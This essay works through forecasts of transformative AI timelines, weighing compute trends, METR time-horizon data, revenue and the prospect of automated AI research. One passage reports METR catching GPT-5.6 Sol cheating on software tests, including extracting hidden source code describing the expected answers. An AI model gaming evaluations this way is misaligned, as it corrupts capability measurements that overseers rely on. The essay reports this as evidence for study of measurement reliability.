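The value of an idea also depends on how much compute is available. According to Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, researchers proposed many successful architectures decades before they had enough compute to make them competitive. Adding the wait for such an idea to work to the wait for enough compute would count the same delay twice. Some of the measured progress in algorithms may therefore also depend on growth in compute, so both could slow together.

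Adding delay to a forecast is easiest to justify when no current method can produce the missing ability at any scale. Efficiency figures measure how much less compute it takes to reach results that models can already achieve, so they are of little help in predicting when a new ability will arrive.

In the worked example, there is a 0.168 chance (0.60 × 0.70 × 0.40) that AI needs to learn on the job, current systems can't, and ordinary improvement will supply the ability. Until now the forecaster has assumed that ordinary improvement would supply the ability without any delay. Suppose it takes 1,000 times as much effective compute, which means a delay of 2.9 years at 10.7-fold growth. With F_trend rising in a straight line as before, the chance of arrival by year ten in these cases is about 0.55 instead of 0.80:

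(0.58 × 0.80) + (0.168 × 0.55) + (0.252 × 0.40) = 0.657

The ten-year forecast falls from 70% to 66%. At 3.6-fold growth it would fall to 62%.

The forecaster then considers where the original 0.80 came from. If it came from a model like Cotra's, which gives some weight to training on very long examples, it may already include the cost of this ability. They think this is as likely as not, so they apply the delay to only half of the 0.168:

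(0.664 × 0.80) + (0.084 × 0.55) + (0.252 × 0.40) = 0.678

This is the same as lowering F_trend from 0.80 to 0.77 and leaving b and F_barrier unchanged. The ten-year forecast is now about 68%.

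## What benchmark trends can and cannot show

A compute forecast estimates when developers will be able to afford a training run of a given size, but not what the resulting system will do. Benchmarks measure abilities directly, so many forecasters also extrapolate test results. A steady rise in those results may answer critics who expect current methods to get stuck, depending on what the tests measure.

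### From METR's tasks to an automated coder

To find a model's time horizon, METR runs it on software tasks of different lengths and fits an S-shaped curve to the fall in its success rate as they get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^k)

An AI system's chance of success on a task can be written as 1/(1 + (L/H)^k), where L is the time a person needs for the task and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The chance of success is 80% when (L/H)^k equals 0.25, so if k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

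The AI Futures Project uses this trend to estimate how much effective compute would give an AI the horizon it thinks an automated coder needs, and projects when developers will have that much. It repeats the calculation with different values for the uncertain inputs to produce a distribution of dates.

A simplified calculation that ignores changes in compute and staff shows how much the forecast date depends on the required horizon and the shape of the curve. It starts from an 80% horizon of three hours, about what METR measured for an Anthropic model in spring 2026. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 5.8 doublings away, and a horizon of 100 working years is 16.

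| How the horizon grows | Years to reach one month | Years to reach 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 3.4 | 9.3 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less time | 1.5 | 2.7 |

In the last row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, because the doubling times of 4, 3.6, 3.24, … months add up to 40. *AI 2027* gave about 40% probability to a curve of this kind with a first doubling of 4.5 months, which reaches infinity after 45 months whatever horizon it starts from. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's median date moved to 2035, but its most likely date was still in 2026.

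Kokotajlo and his colleagues prefer an accelerating curve because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length, which they take to mean an infinite time horizon. But METR scores whether a model completes a task, not whether it does better than a person. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could outperform all of them at every length and still have a finite time horizon.

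The data also can't establish the shape of the trend. In 2025 a computational physicist fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's time-horizon measurements, each with three parameters, and both matched closely. By 2030, one curve reaches infinity and the other reaches a horizon of a few months.

It is also unclear whether the recent pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but, like Kokotajlo, predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027 because there will be little room left to scale up reinforcement learning. Patel pointed out in December 2025 that pretraining had followed a clean trend over many orders of magnitude of compute, while nobody had published a comparable trend for reinforcement learning. He cited Toby Ord's estimate that it would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning to get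 a gain comparable to the step from one GPT model to the next.

Changes to the forecasting model have shifted its dates more than new test results have. With typical settings and an accelerating curve, the horizon model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, in January 2027. Its December 2025 replacement gave December 2031. Only about one of the five extra years came from new estimates of inputs such as the horizon trend. The rest came from assuming slower growth in compute and staff, counting the compute that experiments need, and expecting less help from AI before it reaches the milestone.

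### Coding speed and revenue

In its 16 August 2026 timelines update, the latest as of 24 November, the AI Futures Project added two ways besides time horizons to estimate what an automated coder requires. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had become dissatisfied with time horizons because they didn't know which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would, and because people disagreed widely about the curve.

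They now give most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they extrapolate the extra speed, or uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

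This simple version gives May 2028. The choice of endpoint changes the date much less than it does with time horizons. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20 adds three and a half months, whereas requiring a horizon of 100 years instead of one month adds more than three years at a four-month doubling time.

The starting uplift is the weaker part of the estimate. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff answers averaged about 4, which may well be too high. Starting from 1.2 gives 33 months, and starting from 4 gives 13.

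The revenue method relates the annual revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So far revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

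Kokotajlo dropped his extra year of delay because the three methods agreed. But he chose the inputs for all of them, and he and his colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored their existing views. The methods also share the same projections of compute and research, so a forecaster should give their agreement less weight than agreement between three independent measurements.

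### Adding time for the gaps

*AI 2027* also had a second method, called "benchmarks and gaps", which its forecasters preferred to extending time horizons alone. It treated benchmark success and real work as different things and estimated the time between them:

1. Estimate when AI will match the best human results on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks.
2. Extend the time-horizon trend from there until AI can reliably do month-long coding projects with clear instructions and automatic tests.
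3. Add time for each remaining difference from real work, such as handling much larger codebases, and for making the system fast and cheap enough.
4. Shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up research.

With typical values, the second step took about 18 months and the third about 24, before the speed-up.

The same physicist criticised this method too. *AI 2027* presented a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those choices. The fit also assumed that AI would score well above the best human. The physicist said the third step could not be checked because it consists of guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several corrections and paid a $500 reward for them, but they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and challenged critics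 to build something better.

Listing the gaps was still useful, because a critic can point to a missing ability and ask which step accounts for it. The weakness here is that every gap in the simulation eventually closes, usually within months or a few years. A forecaster who thinks closing one of these gaps might require a new idea should split that step into two cases, one with a short delay and one with the delay distribution used for F_barrier.

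### What a continuing trend does to b

A benchmark trend can also be evidence about whether there is a barrier. For a simple illustration, the forecaster in the worked example goes back to the original numbers, with b at 0.3, F_trend at 0.80 and F_barrier at 0.40. They expect a benchmark to keep improving at its usual pace over the next year with a probability of 0.8 in the trend case and 0.5 in the barrier case. If it does, Bayes's rule gives:

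b = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.21

If the trend breaks, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2:

b = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.52

But if the benchmark doesn't test the missing ability, scores are equally likely to keep rising with or without a barrier, so b doesn't change.

| Result after a year | b | Ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 0.21 | 0.72 |
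| The trend breaks | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Either result, if the benchmark doesn't test the ability | 0.30 | 0.68 |

A break moves the forecast more than twice as far as continuation does, because the forecaster gave continuation a 71% chance beforehand. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible values of b average 0.3, so a forecaster can't justify lowering b today because next year's results will probably be good.

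A break in the trend would also be a reason to lower F_trend, since progress would be slower even without a barrier, and the forecast would then fall below 0.59. The cause of the break matters too. If scores stopped rising because of a chip shortage, that would be a reason to lower F_trend but not evidence of a missing idea.

Related benchmarks, like related claims about past limits, are not independent evidence. If scores on five benchmarks kept rising and the forecaster used 0.8 and 0.5 for each, b would fall from 0.3 to 0.04. That drop is far too large if the same larger models and training methods raised all five scores.

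### Whether success carries over to new problems

People who agree about the scores can still disagree about those two probabilities. In his debate with Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen tried to reconstruct the reasoning of people who are confident that AGI is near. As he describes it, they see AI doing more and more tasks, may accept that it does badly on truly novel ones, and conclude that it will soon do those too. He asked what justifies that conclusion.

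He cares about whether a system originates an idea instead of copying it, and a system can originate an idea that someone else had first. He says children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, while a language model gets the concept from what people have written. If so, a longer list of tasks that models can learn from text is no evidence that they will learn to originate ideas. He also thinks that when a model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people should conclude partly that the task required less of it than they thought.

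Benson-Tilsen also doubts that more text would teach models how to make discoveries, because mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out nearly all the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to them. He thinks most benchmarks would keep improving whether or not there was a barrier, so their improvement should hardly change b in the example.

Demski first compared GPT-1's writing to a primary-school pupil's, GPT-4's to an undergraduate's and Claude 3 Opus's to a graduate student's, and argued that it would be an odd coincidence if this trend stopped around human level. He withdrew this version of the argument after Benson-Tilsen pointed out that models learn mainly from human writing, which would explain why they might stop there.

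Demski's better reply is that originality comes in degrees and that models already have a little. He cited an experiment in which a model trained only on an unnamed function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen answered that the model had only attached a name to concepts it already had. Demski complained that critics can always set the standard for originality just beyond what AI has done so far. He expects that models trained to prove harder and harder theorems will eventually have to invent new abstractions as they reason.

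Demski's reply shows that the induction is possible, but not how far it extends. Models that solve a slightly less familiar problem each year might eventually found a new field, or they might stop well short of it. Benson-Tilsen needs to say in advance which achievement by a model would count against his view.

Their disagreement suggests a test. Demski expected the language models of 2027 to do many of the things that make a bright doctoral student interesting. He took Benson-Tilsen to expect models that had more or less memorised the research literature but couldn't add to it. If Patel is right that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, the mathematical results of 2026 support Demski. They are better evidence than another doubling of the time horizon because nobody had published the answer for a model to memorise. But a program or an expert can check a mathematical proof, and the doubt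 is greatest in fields where work is harder to check.

### Impressive models and useful ones

In December 2025, Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. He said that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that his earlier idea of what such work requires was too narrow.

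His main evidence was revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thought employers would pay trillions for AI that could replace them. He didn't think slow adoption explained why they weren't yet doing so, because an AI worker could read all of a company's files in minutes, and an employer could copy a proven one instead of taking a chance on a new applicant. He expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work.

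Revenue has grown faster than that. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually, a rate that would bring it to roughly $340 billion by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo said at the time that growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and twofold or less would be evidence for longer ones. In August 2026, he and his colleagues noted that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. They expected this to slow and used five- to sevenfold as their typical estimate of current growth.

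By this measure, usefulness is also increasing on the short schedule. It is still low, since $340 billion would be less than 4% of even $10 trillion in wages. Revenue can also understate usefulness, because competition may keep prices well below what the work is worth, or overstate it, because some customers pay for experiments that produce nothing useful.

Productivity evidence is more favourable to Patel. In July 2026, METR compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considered this figure very uncertain. Of six AI models given up to $10,000 each, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The most capable agents were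 better value than people only for budgets up to about $3,300. However, newer models did better than older ones, and the test came before the models released that autumn.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared METR's trend and the *AI 2027* forecast with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than either would suggest. The gap was also widening, because the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than either had implied.

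This is the most direct evidence for Patel's remark, but it has weaknesses. Staff choose which tasks to give an AI, and if they assign harder ones as models improve, the success rate will understate the improvement. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic, and he describes slower growth, not a halt. A forecaster who relied on METR's trend should use this evidence mainly to move F_trend later. It would be a reason to raise b only if real-world performance stopped improving while benchmark scores kept rising.

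### The limits of current measurements

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its tests include tasks that the model usually fails. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. The journalist Timothy B. Lee noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The next model to set a record, Claude Mythos Preview, reached "at least 16 hours", but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

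Near this ceiling, choices about how to analyse the data start to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. How cheating is scored matters much more. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model cheating in several ways, including extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts. That is a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, and METR didn't consider any of the figures reliable.

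Other problems would remain even with longer tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic, because a program must be able to score them and they rarely penalise mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion goes too far if applied to comparisons between models, because a bias that affects all of them equally would not change the growth rate. But Kokotajlo noticed that the people METR timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled, so the bias may vary with task length.

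METR has since broadened its tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a low-budget version of the training contest and a set of conceptual arguments to assess (METR, 2026). The latest results, as of late November, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The new version of the tests includes more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks.

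Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but judgement lags behind coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results give Benson-Tilsen's objection some support, but one round of testing can't show whether models are stuck or just further behind. A score of zero is especially uninformative, because a model could improve a great deal before it produced its first useful evaluation.

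Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that another METR study from the same month estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The case for acceleration depends partly on unreleased Anthropic models. Public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for b.

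In the worked example, the missing ability is learning on the job. METR's time-horizon tasks are separate, so a model can keep doing better without learning anything from one task that helps with the next. The forecaster therefore leaves b at 0.252, and with F_trend at 0.77 and F_barrier at 0.40, the ten-year forecast stays at 68%. A test like Continual Learning Bench, which measures how much systems improve with experience, would be more informative. If its scores rose steadily for a year, and the forecaster had assigned that result the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, b would fall to 0.17 and the forecast would rise to about 71%.

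## If AI research is automated before the property is found

The delay distribution behind F_barrier assumes that people will search for the missing idea at about the same pace as in the past. Daniel Kokotajlo and Abram Demski both doubt this. They expect AI that still lacks some human abilities to speed up AI research, and the faster research to supply those abilities soon afterwards. Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 depends on the same argument.

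### What the argument assumes

Kokotajlo thinks scaled-up current systems could plausibly automate almost all of AI research without humanlike continual learning. He wrote in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post that once research had accelerated dramatically, new paradigms would "start to happen soon after".

Demski's version, from his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, requires less of AI. He took from *AI 2027* the point that language models only have to keep improving at what AI research requires, and their other abilities can catch up later. Companies already concentrate on programming and on long independent tasks. If AI takes over the laborious parts of research, human engineers will have more time to think creatively, and Demski expects that they will more and more often find changes of method as large as reasoning training.

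Both versions need two premises:

1. AI can do much of AI research without the missing property.
2. Faster AI research shortens the search for that property.

The second can fail even if the first holds. For example, AI might make today's training methods much cheaper without bringing anyone closer to a new one. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that experts at the centre's July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, and that some saw AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

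### The circularity objection

Some critics think the argument is circular. Research changes constantly and offers few examples to learn from, so it seems to require the quick, flexible learning that current systems lack. If so, AI can't do the research that would give it this ability, and people would have to find the missing idea first.

Benson-Tilsen's objection is narrower. He agrees that AI can speed up the work that leads to AGI, but thinks it unlikely to speed it up much more than twofold. In his view, someone with ten times as much spare time doesn't have ten times as many fundamental ideas. Most people never have one, a lucky few have one, and each takes deep familiarity with a problem and a long struggle. He also thinks AI companies are mostly working on other things, so tripling the speed of their current work would do little to bring AGI closer.

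The circularity objection has little force against Demski's version, in which people still do the inventing. Kokotajlo's version is more exposed because AI would do nearly everything. How exposed it is depends on which parts of research need the missing property. If that property is learning on the job, as in the worked example, a rough assessment looks like this:

| Part of research | Why it might need learning on the job | Could AI manage without it? |
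|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Programmers get to know a codebase over months | Probably, since the code, its tests and written notes contain most of what a model needs |
| Running experiments | Researchers learn which set-ups tend to fail | Mostly, because many failures show up within a single session |
| Choosing directions | Good judgement comes from years of seeing what works | Unclear, though training on many past projects might be enough |
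| Inventing new approaches | New theories build on ideas that nobody has yet written down | Doubtful, if Steven Byrnes is right that a network with frozen weights can't learn in an open-ended way |

The answers depend on which property is missing. If models lack originality, as Benson-Tilsen believes, they will struggle with the last two rows no matter how much they remember. If they lack the kind of physical understanding LeCun describes, they might not need it for any of the four rows, because AI research takes place almost entirely on computers. The automated-research argument is therefore strongest against claims about properties that matter least for AI research.

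### What AI companies report

Most figures on AI doing AI research come from companies that sell AI systems. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

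Anthropic published a broader measure the same month, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), describes its design. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude analyzed how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator rated the level of automation on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works alone).

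Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic uses "leads" (AL4) for work in which AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least did large parts under close direction (AL3 or above). Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

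The index shows how much work AI does, which is different from how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% in no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast:

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

Help with the remaining tasks would raise that figure, and time spent checking Claude's work would lower it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The ratings also come from Anthropic's own model. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor key metrics.

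*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several direct estimates of the speed-up, which vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey put their speed-up at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for its staff. Anthropic also said that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. All of these figures are self-reported, and lines of code are a poor measure of research because AI may write longer programs.

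METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, included in the company's February risk report, for its sample size, framing and insufficiently detailed questions. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. But METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which gives Kokotajlo and Demski some support.

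Benchmarks avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they measure a smaller part of the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a known result tests whether a model can code and run experiments, but not whether it would have thought of them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. It suggests also tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour.

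Anthropic itself thinks Claude is still weak at choosing what to work on. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Claude runs well-specified experiments extremely quickly but is much weaker at judging which goals are worth pursuing, a skill researchers call taste.

### A test of open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this part of the job from outside the companies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one question per agent. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the tabular data a model receives has changed in character. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model,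 GPU credits for experiments, and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the surrounding software. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But neither agent made substantial progress on its research question. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

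Both agents began with hypotheses much like those in the original research, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. A subagent reviewed their drafts and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats when they should have changed their approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

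These results support the first premise for coding and running experiments, but count against it for choosing research directions. They don't clearly show that research requires learning on the job. The agents had access to the criticisms but failed to act on them, which looks more like poor judgement than an inability to retain experience. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, bad judgement or premature commitment to one idea.

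If judgement is the main problem, ordinary improvements to current systems might fix it. The subagent's final reviews found many of the same faults as the human experts, so developers might be able to use such reviews as a reward in reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues suggest this but can't say whether it would work. Both papers it reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

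Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The models also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Evidence on newer models is mixed. Brendan Halstead cited encouraging early results on Claude Opus 5's research judgement, but the results of METR's test of how well models design evaluations are not encouraging.

Kirgis and colleagues also note that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Much of that development may consist of improving results on a known measure, which agents already do well. In that case, AI could greatly speed up the work behind the trend forecast while hardly helping with the search for a missing idea.

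### From faster research to a shorter search

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, without more people or chips. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which makes research more productive, which produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

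They estimate the first term at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the third term at about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index (6.5 × ln 3). The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, so each point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

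If each point raised research productivity by 15%, seven points would make research nearly three times as productive, roughly enough to produce the next tripling in the same time as the last. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points would less than double productivity, and each tripling would take longer unless companies kept adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on engineers' reports of their own speed-up. They also think the figure has been rising.

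Missing the threshold doesn't refute Kokotajlo or Demski, because a single lasting doubling of research speed would shorten the search even if it never led to another. But the speedup has to apply to the research that could produce the missing idea, and the model includes reasons it might not.

AI will probably help with some parts of research much more than others. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls to 50.5% of its original level, slightly less than a twofold gain, and progress then stalls until someone improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. If the missing idea is a new architecture, AI would speed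 up the search for it less than it speeds up other research.

A shortage of chips could also delay the search. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. If researchers can judge a new idea only by training a large model with it, adding AI researchers will mostly lengthen the wait for chips. An attempt to measure how far labour can replace compute for experiments was inconclusive.

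The AI Futures Project's model includes the same constraint. As coding becomes faster, experiments use up the available compute, and further progress depends increasingly on taste, meaning the ability to get more out of each experiment. Once AI had fully automated research, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. Eli Lifland thought companies might partly avoid the compute shortage by using a vast supply of AI labour for research that needs fewer experiments.

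Signs that AI progress is speeding up overall don't show whether automated research can find the missing property either. More spending or more reinforcement learning could also explain the faster pace in the METR study that Zvi reported. Even if automated research is the cause, the gains could all have come from refining existing methods.

### The effect on the forecast

In the worked example, the forecaster allowed eight years for the search and used Lindy's law, with nine years gone since the transformer. If AI doubles the speed of the search from now on, those eight years count as sixteen:

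16 / (16 + 9) × 0.85 = 0.54

(0.748 × 0.77) + (0.252 × 0.54) = 0.712

F_barrier rises from 0.40 to 0.54, and the ten-year forecast rises from 68% to 71%. A doubling is about the most that Benson-Tilsen considers likely. The table shows how other assumptions change the result:

| What AI does to the search | Eight years count as | F_barrier | Ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because inventing the idea needs the missing property | 8 | 0.40 | 68% |
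| Doubles the speed of half the work, while the other half waits for experiments | 10.7 | 0.46 | 69% |
| Doubles research speed, using Davidson's way of counting attempts | 12 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Doubles the speed of the whole search | 16 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Makes the whole search ten times as fast | 80 | 0.76 | 77% |

In the second row, even infinitely fast AI would only double the overall speed, because half the work would still take as long as before. The third row follows Davidson in counting each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one attempt. Faster research makes that total grow more quickly, so each further attempt takes more work. If the field would otherwise keep growing at 11% a year, doubling its speed would fit about twelve years' worth of attempts into eight years.

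The forecaster also has to estimate how much AI would speed up research *if there is a barrier*. Lacking a property needed for transformative AI may also prevent AI from doing some research, so a speed-up is less likely in the barrier case than overall. If the forecaster then gives a 50% chance that AI doubles the speed of the search and a 50% chance that it has no effect, F_barrier is 0.47 and the ten-year forecast is 69%.

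Faster research could also raise F_trend, but many trend forecasts already account for it, including the AI Futures Project's model and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. A forecaster who took F_trend from one of these should not raise it again for faster research.

The effect on the ten-year forecast is small mainly because b is only 0.252. Someone certain of a barrier would raise their forecast by the full 14 points, from 40% to 54%. Doubling the search speed also makes a very long wait less likely. On the forecaster's earlier assumptions, if there is a barrier, the chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived by year 25 falls from 32% to 21%.
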